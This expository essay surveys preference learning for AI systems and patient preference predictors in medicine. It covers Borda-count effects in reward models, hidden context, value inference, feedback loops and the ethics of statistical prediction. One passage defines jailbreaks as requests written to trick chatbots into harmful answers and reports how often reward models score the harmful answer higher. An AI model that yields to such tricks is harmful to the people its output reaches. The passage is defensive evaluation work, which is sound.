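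Suppose that 60% of users gain 1 from answer x and nothing from answer y, and the other 40% gain 5 from y and nothing from x. The average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for x and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for y. But x wins 60% of the comparisons. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of choosing x over y is

e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

where u(x) and u(y) are the scores. To make this equal 60%, u(x) has to exceed u(y) by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot will learn to give everyone x.

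A better learning method would not help, because the labels would be the same if the 60% gained 5 from x and the 40% gained only 1 from y, and then x would be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit.

They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. A rater's identity is hidden context, and so are her mood and her reading of the instructions. They show that standard preference learning deals with hidden context by ranking the options according to a voting rule, the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another option. (The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally likely to come up. Real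 datasets are less tidy, so the match will be only approximate.)

The Borda count can go against the majority as well as against the average benefit. Suppose there is a third answer, z. The 60% rank the answers x, y, z, and the 40% rank them y, z, x.

| Answer | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against z | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
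| z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Including z, an answer that nobody ranks first, reverses the order of x and y. Now y gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer x to y and nobody has changed their view of either.

Raters can also gain by lying under this rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer z to y, y's Borda count would fall to 40%, z's would rise to 50%, and x would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may therefore misreport their preferences to influence what the system learns.

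Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that including this information makes the 80% of users with high incomes worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but raters prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If the developer had recorded each rater's income, the reward model could have learned that the two groups want different things. The category would then be used as evidence about the user, which is the sensible way to use categories.

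Pooling is less dangerous when hidden context affects every option in the same way. If ratings differ only by random errors that follow the same distribution for every rater and option, the Borda count and the average benefit generally give the same ranking. The two rankings differ when a few people care very strongly about a particular option, because the Borda count gives too little weight to extreme gains and losses.

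A developer might defend that feature because it is hard to compare one person's gain of 5 with another's gain of 1, and a rule that counted strength of feeling would favour whoever claimed to feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But the developer should then choose the voting rule for a reason, and most developers using RLHF have probably never considered that they are using one.

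### Detecting disagreement in the ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed remedy is *distributional preference learning*. Instead of one score for each answer, the reward model learns a range of scores. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that x beats y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a large σ. The developer can then calculate what share of the variance in scores the answers themselves explain. Whatever remains is due to hidden context.

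A test of the method used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the training data did not show which standard applied to which pair. Answers explained 89% of the variance when the reward model was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the standards without those labels.

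Such a conflict can matter for safety. A *jailbreak* is a request written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and that answer is often more "helpful" than a refusal. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. It also shows how often each model agreed with raters about which of two answers to harmless requests was more helpful. The cautious version judges an answer by the bottom 1% of that answer's range of scores.

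| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the range of scores to avoid answers that might be very bad by one of the standards. Learning the range did not help by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a chatbot could be different.

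This kind of caution is appropriate when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, but it would not help the 40% who gain 5 from answer y. If x and y are the only answers compared, the version based on μ and σ would still give x the higher average score, because x wins more than half the time. The method can show a developer that people disagree about an answer, but she still has to collect other data to find out who disagrees and how much it matters to them.

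In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to recover some of the missing context afterwards. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and had GPT-4o suggest why each rater had preferred the winning answer. They then reduced its 4,469 different descriptions to 21 categories. The most common was clarity, which applied to 48% of the choices, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

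These categories would help a developer whose users want different things. A reward model that pools people who want thorough answers with people who want short ones may suit neither group, whereas separate scores for thoroughness and conciseness would let each user choose. But GPT-4o guessed the reasons for people's choices. When 50 people looked at some of the same choices, they picked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they too were guessing at strangers' reasons. The 21 categories cover over 89% of the descriptions. Vodrahalli and colleagues present this as 89% of the variation between individuals, which descriptions of separate choices can't measure.

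### Values and surface features

Even a complete record of a person's choices may not show what that person wants. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain her options, and who all happen to be family doctors. A healthcare assistant could learn that she wants doctors who explain things, or that she wants family doctors. If it learns that she wants family doctors, it will steer her away from a surgeon who explains things well.

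The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether a language model learns a user's *deep values* or the *shallow preferences* that coincide with them. In each test, the user always prefers one deep value to another, such as avoiding harm to correcting past errors. The deep values come from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The user's choices also always match a shallow preference, such as liking an AI agent that adapts to its user better than one that behaves consistently. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 of these choices, then has to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but does not adapt or one that adapts but puts correcting errors first.

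Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers. The models followed the deep value only 30% of the time, and every model was significantly below 50%, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the average to 25%, and an explicit instruction to go by the deep value raised it to only 33%.

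These are old models, and the 30% has to be interpreted carefully. The value and the shallow preference predict every choice in the examples equally well, so the examples contain no evidence about which one the user cares about. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thinks the shallow preference is more likely should still think so after 40 examples. Consistent with this, the models did no better with 40 examples than with 5. The benchmark measures what models assume when the examples don't favor either explanation, so an answer based on the shallow preference is not necessarily a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value.

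It is also unclear how well people would do. Participants in one of the validation studies correctly predicted 91% of choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Language models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. So the difficulty seems to be working out a value from someone's choices, which people may find hard too.

The result for explicit instructions is harder to excuse, since those models were told to look for a value and still usually followed the shallow preference. An assistant with this habit could harm a user who cares more about her values than about her AI agent's style. In the example of the doctors, one question would resolve the ambiguity. A developer can resolve it in advance by collecting training data that includes choices in which the value and the surface feature favor different options.

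### When the observer and the person use different categories

A system may also misread someone's choices because it categorizes things differently than she does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and much prefers the local bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and she can reach it only by walking through an unlocked building. But Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who distinguishes between locked and unlocked buildings, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the fast food restaurant.

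Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake. Given Alice's route ζ, it calculates P(R | ζ), the probability of each reward function R, and assumes she plans with an accurate picture of the world, T. Rane and colleagues instead infer both what she wants and how she sees the world by calculating P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the simplified picture she may be using.

They compared the two methods on simulated walkers in mazes with two goals. In the hardest case, the walker did not know about the shortcuts through the blocks, and only one of the three mazes had a route to her preferred goal that didn't use a shortcut. She went to her preferred goal in that maze and to the other goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred the goal she had visited more often. The joint method inferred her preference correctly, because a walker who preferred the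 goal she visited once, but didn't know about the shortcuts, would take exactly those three routes.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse the standard method's behaviour can be than the joint method's:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

R_max is the largest possible reward for one action, and D measures how far the person's picture of the world differs from the real one. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The first fraction is 90 × R_max when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 × R_max when γ is 0.99. So a small difference in categories can greatly reduce the reward when someone plans far ahead, though the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit.

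People seem to handle the problem better than the standard method. When 100 participants watched the same routes, their judgments of what the walker wanted were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's. But the researchers had also asked them whether the walker knew about the shortcuts, which may have prompted them to consider it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants still applies to the joint method. The method works because the researchers assumed that Alice plans sensibly and that she could see the maze in only two ways. A real person might be using categories that the designer never thought of.

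### Data that confirm the assumption

All the labels so far came from people or institutions that the system did not influence. Once a system is in use, its own decisions affect the data it learns from next. Orbitz, for instance, found that Macintosh users booked expensive hotels more often than other users did, and began showing them pricier options. That finding may well have reflected a real difference in taste, but later bookings would be much weaker evidence of one.

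Suppose that Macintosh and PC users have identical tastes, and half of each group wants an expensive hotel. In both groups, 20% of people book the hotel at the top of the page, and the rest book the kind they want. The site puts expensive hotels at the top for Macintosh users and cheap ones for PC users. Among Macintosh users, 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% will book an expensive hotel, compared with 40% of PC users. The site's analysts will find that Macintosh users are 50% more likely to book expensive hotels, and will see no reason to change the order. A million more bookings would make the two percentages more precise, but wouldn't show the analysts that the groups have the same tastes.

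The site could discover the mistake by showing hotels in random order to a small share of users. Among those users, 50% of each group would book an expensive hotel.

A system that never experiments can also get stuck after an unlucky start. Suppose that 70% of a group would like dish A and 50% would like dish B. A caterer's software tries each dish on one guest, then always serves whichever dish has satisfied the larger share of guests so far. There is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that the first guest dislikes A and the second likes B. A's score is then 0%, and B's score will always be higher because one guest liked it. The software will therefore serve B to every later guest in the group. About half of them will be satisfied, and the software's records will contain no evidence that A would have satisfied 70%.

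Arrest records are a real example of this kind of influence on a label. Courts in the United States estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime using software that predicts future arrests, but arrests also depend on where police patrol. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. If a police force sent more officers wherever software predicted more arrests, the extra officers would make extra arrests, and the predictions would appear to come true.

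Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined the label using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They compared a model that used only age and past arrests with one that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. To judge which predicted crime better, they had to simulate the crimes, because nobody has a record of offences the police did not detect. The answer depended on what they assumed about the link between district and crime, and more arrest data could not have shown which assumption was right.

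Feedback on preferences is even harder to study, because a system can change what people want as well as what it records. Macintosh users who have seen expensive hotels for years may come to expect them. If the site then listed hotels in random order, it would find a real difference in taste, but one it had helped create. To detect its own influence, the site would have to compare its regular customers with people who had never used it.

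### The objection to preferences as a target

Some critics think the deeper mistake is using preferences as the target at all. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI systems with human values. They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not specify whose values the system should follow. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, finds that researchers often use the term "value alignment" imprecisely.

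The 79% figure is rough. Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. But two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree about 67% of the time. The reviewers agreed more clearly on whether a paper relied on preferences.

How Smart and colleagues chose the papers also affects the results. They started from four highly cited papers and searched for others that cited them. At least three of the four are about training on human preferences or feedback, so it is not surprising that most of the papers citing them used preferences too. The review describes the dominant approach well, but it is weaker evidence about research on AI and human values as a whole.

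Its criticism of that approach is still serious, because readers can't tell whether labels represent something badly if a paper doesn't explain what they're supposed to represent. Smart and colleagues also note that many researchers now replace human raters with language models, which could carry the flattening seen in simulated groups into the labels. Some papers are more careful. Smart and colleagues quote one on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which acknowledges that the model was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

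One could reply that every training method needs something it can measure. Nobody can put a value directly into a calculation, so a developer who rejected preferences would need another stand-in, such as people's answers to questions about their principles or an expert's judgment of whether an assistant had met the expectations of its role. Smart and colleagues accept part of this, since they call on researchers to "operationalize" values in a more representative way.

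Developers need some stand-in, but that does not justify any particular one. Total spending and the number of chronic conditions are both imperfect labels for health need, and spending hid most of the difference in need between Black and White patients. Developers can compare labels in the same way if they collect better evidence for even a small sample of people. For a chatbot trained on pairwise choices, a developer could contact a few hundred users from each group a month later and ask whether the answers helped them and how much that mattered. Low-income students who had never heard of Pell Grants might not know what they had missed, so the developer would also have to check whether they received the aid they were entitled to.

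## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Doctors usually can't ask an unconscious patient anything, before or after they decide, whereas a developer who doubts her labels can ask some users whether the system helped them. The doctors' decision may also determine whether the patient lives. Philosophers and doctors have therefore argued in more detail about using categories to predict patients' wishes than about most other uses of categories.

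Doctors look first for an *advance directive*, a document stating what treatment a person would want if they became unable to decide. Many people never write one, and a directive may not cover the illness the person later gets. In these cases a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides by *substituted judgment*, which means trying to make the choice the patient would have made. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, quote standard guidance for surrogates, which is to imagine the patient waking "for a few moments" and making the decision.

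Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when important ones arise. If nobody knows anything about a patient's preferences or values, the surrogate should choose what would benefit the patient most, based on what a reasonable person would want. So even this last resort relies on a very broad category, reasonable people.

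### How often surrogates are right

To test surrogates, researchers ask mentally competent people which treatments they would want in hypothetical cases, such as a stroke that left them in a coma, and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

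Shalowitz and colleagues also found that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. Other evidence is more mixed. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Across the review's studies, agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

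People often compare the 68% with the 50% that a coin toss would achieve, but that comparison can mislead. Suppose that 80% of patients would refuse some treatment, and that surrogates know this but know nothing else about their own relatives. If they guess "refuse" at random 80% of the time, they will be right

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. They would have done better to guess "refuse" every time, which would be right in 80% of cases. On a question that divides patients evenly, however, a surrogate can be right 68% of the time only by knowing something about the patient. We therefore can't tell from the 68% how well surrogates know their relatives unless we also know how far patients agreed with one another.

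### A prediction without personal facts

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule they called a population-based treatment indicator. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. If the chance is lower, it predicts that he would refuse.

The rule came from surveys of what Americans in general want. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The indicator considered only the patient's medical situation, not age, sex, religion or anything else, so it made the same prediction for everyone in that situation.

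The indicator was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Surrogates did better than their usual 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier. Many involved familiar subjects such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

On these scenarios, surrogates predicted their relatives' wishes no better on average than an indicator based on what most people want. But the choice of scenarios may have favoured the indicator. Shalowitz and colleagues left out scenarios whose outcomes the national surveys did not cover, and a relative's knowledge might have been most useful in those. Many of the remaining scenarios also gave no numerical odds, so the researchers based the indicator's predictions on the wording. For instance, if a scenario described recovery as "unlikely", the indicator predicted that the patient would refuse.

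Two methods can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If the indicator and the surrogate are each right 78% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree in 66% of cases. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Consulting both would not raise accuracy above 78%, but it would show doctors which cases are uncertain. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because surrogates also think about what most people would want and so make some of the same mistakes as the indicator.

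Shalowitz and colleagues expected that a predictor that used personal characteristics would do better than surrogates, but they tested only a base rate, so their result does not show this. As with any label, a patient's age or religion would improve the best guess only if most people in different groups wanted different things.

### Adding demographic facts

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building the fuller version, which they named the patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and marital status. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

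Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. Doctors and surrogates could discuss it along with everything else they knew, or follow it unless the surrogate objected. The strongest option was to follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first test of a predictor of this kind trained with machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey of older adults to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on facts that hospital records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three models predicted these wishes more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy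 of up to 70.6%.

That figure is less impressive given the base rate. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed answers from 1,469 participants aged 58 or over in the same Swiss survey programme and estimated that 65.2% of that age group wanted CPR. Guessing that everyone wanted it would therefore be right about 65% of the time, only 5 points below the best model's accuracy. The two samples differ, so the comparison is approximate.

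If the demographic model did at least as well as that constant guess, which was right 65% of the time, the personal information added at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

A small average gain in accuracy can still be useful if predictions improve more for some patients than for others. Suppose a model gave half the patients an 86% chance of wanting CPR and the other half a 45% chance, and both figures were correct. About 65% of all patients would want CPR, and the model would be right 70.5% of the time, almost exactly as in the Swiss test. Doctors would learn a good deal about the first half and hardly anything about the second. To judge a predictor, we therefore need to know how often it makes confident predictions and how often those predictions are right.

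A more serious difficulty is that many people answer questions about CPR without knowing how rarely it works. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside a hospital survive to leave hospital. Only 9.3% of Meier and colleagues' respondents chose the correct range, 0–25%. These respondents were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR than the rest, after adjusting for age, health and other characteristics.

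If knowing the odds caused that whole difference, telling everyone else the odds would reduce the share who want CPR from 65% to about 49%. It may also be that people decided against CPR first and then read more about it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most patients declined CPR after a doctor explained the chance of survival.

People's survey answers are thus a proxy for what they would choose if they understood the treatment. A predictor that reproduces those answers perfectly will also reproduce the misunderstanding. A wife who knows that her husband would want CPR only if it was likely to work may predict that he would refuse it. Her prediction would count as wrong if he had said yes in the survey, even though he might have said no if he had known the odds.

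### A model of one patient

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose using the patient's own records instead of group statistics. They would further train an existing language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want, how certain he would be and how much he would want his family involved.

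Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to keep receiving food and water through a tube. A demographic predictor might indicate that most young women like her would not, while a personalised one based on her own writing might indicate that she would.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model is of little use whether or not the patient's records contain the answer. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want a feeding tube, her family should read that message, and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. Training a model on the message discards those details. If S never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns from its original training data. It may answer in S's own style, so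 her family could easily mistake a guess based on other people for evidence about her.

Marchegiani would instead have an AI system search the patient's records and show the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

Her argument works best when the records contain either a clear statement or nothing relevant. Many patients probably fall in between. S may have written nothing about feeding tubes but turned down several treatments because of their side effects, nursed a grandmother with dementia, and complained to friends about depending on other people. Her family might struggle to judge what these clues add up to, and a well-tested model could help. But Marchegiani is right that the family needs to know where an answer comes from. A developer could show this by running the model with and without S's own records. If the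 answer barely changed, her family would know that the prediction was based mostly on people in general.

It is uncertain whether language models can use such clues well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a person's choices between treatments and predicted their other choices with 70.5% accuracy. In an experiment that varied the number of sample questions, accuracy rose from 53% with five questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

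*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of people's moral decisions about who should receive a kidney. Language models' predictions improved little or not at all when the models were given 20 of a person's decisions. Those decisions were informative, since a small neural network fitted to the same 20 was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The decisions were about other people's treatment, though, and people's wishes about their own treatment may be harder to predict.

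Earp and colleagues had not finished a formal test of their predictor by April 2026. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns a person's priorities by asking them about scenarios, and reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. We can't judge that figure without knowing how often guessing the most common answer would have agreed with them.

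*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes the field as a race towards increasingly complex models. It reports that eighteen years after the first proposal, no clinic had adopted one.

### The limits of any test

Even a good survey result would leave doubts about real patients. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can fully check a prediction about someone who has lost capacity. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, he can't tell them whether they were right. A patient who recovers can answer, but the illness may have changed what he wants.

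Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity. The predictors would use only information from before the illness. Researchers could compare the predictions with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, with what they say afterwards. This would be better than asking healthy people about hypothetical illnesses, although it would still miss everyone who lost capacity suddenly.

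*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients make unpredictable changes to their preferences about end-of-life care. It is therefore unreasonable to expect perfect accuracy from either a predictor or a surrogate, just as it was for the simulated survey participants, whose real counterparts did not always repeat their own answers. Surrogates may sometimes seem ignorant of a patient's wishes because the patient has been inconsistent.

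### Whether a prediction denies people's freedom to choose

Some objections would apply even to an accurate predictor. One, which Sharadin sets out in his paper on naked statistical evidence, is that the predictor treats a patient's choice as fixed by the groups he belongs to. Few of us would accept that we refuse a treatment *because* we are white, unmarried and in our thirties. We think we have reasons for refusing and could have chosen differently.

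But predicting a person's choice from their group membership does not require assuming that the membership causes the choice. Sharadin gives the example of a dinner guest who knows that his host listens to public radio and that such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He brings wine because he wants to bring something she will enjoy. He need not think that the radio made her like wine, or that she can't help liking it.

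She might still be offended if he explained his choice by saying, "Well, I know you listen to NPR!" Sharadin suggests the remark seems to imply that she likes wine only because people like her do. If the guest adds that he was going by what NPR listeners tend to prefer, he removes that implication, and she has no reason to stay offended.

This reply answers the charge that prediction denies free choice, but a patient could still complain that doctors paid too little attention to him. Similarly, if the host had told the guest last week that she was tired of wine, his explanation would not excuse him for forgetting.

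### The case of the blue bus

A different worry comes from how courts treat statistical evidence. In an example that Sharadin discusses, a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company operates 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company operates the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness testifies that the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, her testimony lowers the odds that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, which is still a 96% chance. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not, yet most American courts would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable on this evidence.

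Lawyers call this *naked statistical evidence*, meaning statistics about a group with no evidence about the particular case. Sharadin argues that a patient preference predictor faces the same problem. He imagines a patient who refused extensive palliative care in his advance directive. The hospital's ethics board provides it anyway, because 99.94% of people with his characteristics want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but the board could be right about what the patient wants. If one directive in a thousand misstates its writer's wishes, there is about a 63% chance that he wants the care. Many people will still think that the board has wronged him.

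Sharadin concludes that if naked statistics are a real problem in court, they should worry us in hospital too, and for the same reason. He is inclined to think they are not a real problem in either place.

One reply in defense of predictors is that doctors would use the statistics along with whatever the family knows, so they would rarely rely on statistics alone. This is true for most patients, but not for someone like Mr T, who has no family or friends. Yet a predictor would be most useful for patients like him, when doctors have little else to go on.

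A better reply is that the court has a default and the doctors often do not. If Jane's evidence is too weak, the court can dismiss her claim and leave the company alone. Mr T's doctors must either insert the feeding tube or leave it out, and if they ignore the statistics, they will still be acting on some guess about what he wants. This reply is weaker when medicine does have a default, as with CPR, which doctors usually attempt unless they have clear evidence that the patient would refuse it.

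Sharadin's parity is doubtful because courts also have a reason to reject bare statistics that has nothing to do with accuracy. If courts held the Blue Bus Company responsible whenever nobody could identify a blue bus, the Red Bus Company would have less reason to drive carefully. Predicting that Mr T would refuse a tube doesn't give anyone a similar incentive to behave badly.

Neither reply explains why it is wrong to override the directive, in which the patient has already said what he wants. That example raises a separate objection, that predicting a choice is different from making one.

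### Reasons the patient would reject

The philosopher Stephen John argues that doctors can fail to respect a patient even if they give him the treatment he would have chosen. Earp and colleagues explain that, on a strong version of this view, people who decide for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that he would have taken into account. A devout Catholic of 85 might think that her faith is a good reason to accept or refuse treatment but that her age is not. A predictor would use both if they improved its accuracy.

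One reply is that her age, like a taste for basketball in Mr T's case, would only be evidence of what she wants. The doctors' reason for withholding a treatment would be that she probably doesn't want it, and she would presumably accept that as a reason.

The reply seems right about most cases. Taken strictly, John's rule would also exclude much of the knowledge that makes relatives useful. A husband may know that his wife says yes to doctors when she is frightened and regrets it afterwards. She would hardly count her own timidity as a reason for refusing an operation, but he would be foolish to ignore it when working out what she wanted.

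However, some people care how others decide for them as well as what they decide. Suppose including a woman's birthplace would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 60% to 70%, but she has said she doesn't want it to influence her treatment. Using it would make her more likely to get the treatment she wants, but it would go against her wish about how the decision is made. Doctors then have to weigh the two, and accuracy doesn't automatically take priority. If she has left no such instruction, they have much less reason to give up the 10 percentage points.

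Earp and colleagues offer their personalised predictor partly as an answer to John. It helps only in part, because a patient would not necessarily accept personal data as reasons. Earp and colleagues mention shopping and browsing histories as possible sources. A woman's grocery orders are specific to her, but she might find it stranger for doctors to infer her dying wishes from them than from her age.

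### Predicting a choice and making one

Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is an act as well as a piece of evidence. A person who signs one settles what should happen to her, much as a person who makes a will settles who gets her house. The house goes to the niece she named even if her relatives can prove she was fonder of her nephew.

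The objection explains why the ethics board was wrong to override the patient's directive. The board treated his decision as one more clue about his preferences. Doctors therefore have a strong reason to follow a valid directive even when statistics suggest the patient would want something else.

The objection that a prediction is not an act of the patient's will gives much less reason to avoid a predictor when there is no directive. A surrogate's guess is not an act of the patient's will either, so the objection can't favour the surrogate over the algorithm. It could favour her if the patient had appointed her, because replacing her with a more accurate predictor would override his choice of who should decide.

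Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write advance directives as into predicting the wishes of those who haven't. Earp and colleagues report that Ballantyne and Style suggest combining the two, by using a personalised predictor to draft a directive while the person can still correct it. If she reads the draft, changes what is wrong and signs it, it becomes a statement of her wishes. But she may sign without much thought, so a well-designed system would ask her about the choices it was least certain of before showing her its predictions.

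### The claim to be treated as an individual

Several of these objections rest on the idea that everyone has a claim to be treated as an individual. The idea is appealing, but it is hard to say what it requires. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, argues that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. We trust a witness who had a clear view because such witnesses are usually right. Similarly, we trust a patient's diary because people usually mean what they write in one.

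In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that treating someone as an individual can't mean avoiding statistics. He takes it to mean, roughly, using all the relevant information one can reasonably obtain. Doctors who consulted only a table of ages and races would fail this test if Mr T's old medical notes were in the next room. If they had searched thoroughly and still had only the table, using it would not wrong him in this respect.

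In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that we should give proper weight to evidence of how a person has used her freedom to shape her own life, where we can reasonably get it. He also thinks we should avoid judging her in a way that belittles her ability to choose for herself. A patient's record of refusing treatment is evidence of how she has used her freedom, and so is a religion she adopted at 40, but her age is not.

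Eidelson can accept Schauer's point that a diary and a table of ages both support predictions through generalisations, and still reply that the diary records what the patient has made of her life. The harder question for him is what doctors should do when the less personal evidence is more accurate. If an old diary entry suggests a 55% chance that she would want a treatment, and people of her age and condition refuse it 90% of the time, giving the diary special weight could lead doctors to treat her against her wishes. Respecting her as an individual can't require them to take that risk, unless the diary records an actual decision about treatment.

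### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The philosopher Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, and not only by what we do. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with something that happened to the historian John Hope Franklin in 1995. He was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building may well have been staff, so her guess may have been likely to be right. In Basu's view, her belief would still have wronged him.

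David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject this in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*. ("Doxastic" means to do with belief.) They accept that people are often hurt by what others believe about them, but deny that the beliefs themselves wrong anyone. Someone who agrees with them can still object that the woman at the club gave Franklin an order without checking who he was, when she could easily have asked.

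Mr T's doctors are in a different position because they can't ask him. Basu's argument also applies more clearly to Dr J's conclusion than to a predictor's output. Dr J went from "Black patients tend to want more treatment" to suggesting that Mr T would want the tubes. A doctor who instead thinks "there is a 60% chance, given the little we know" has not made up her mind about him and remains open to anything that turns up in his old records.

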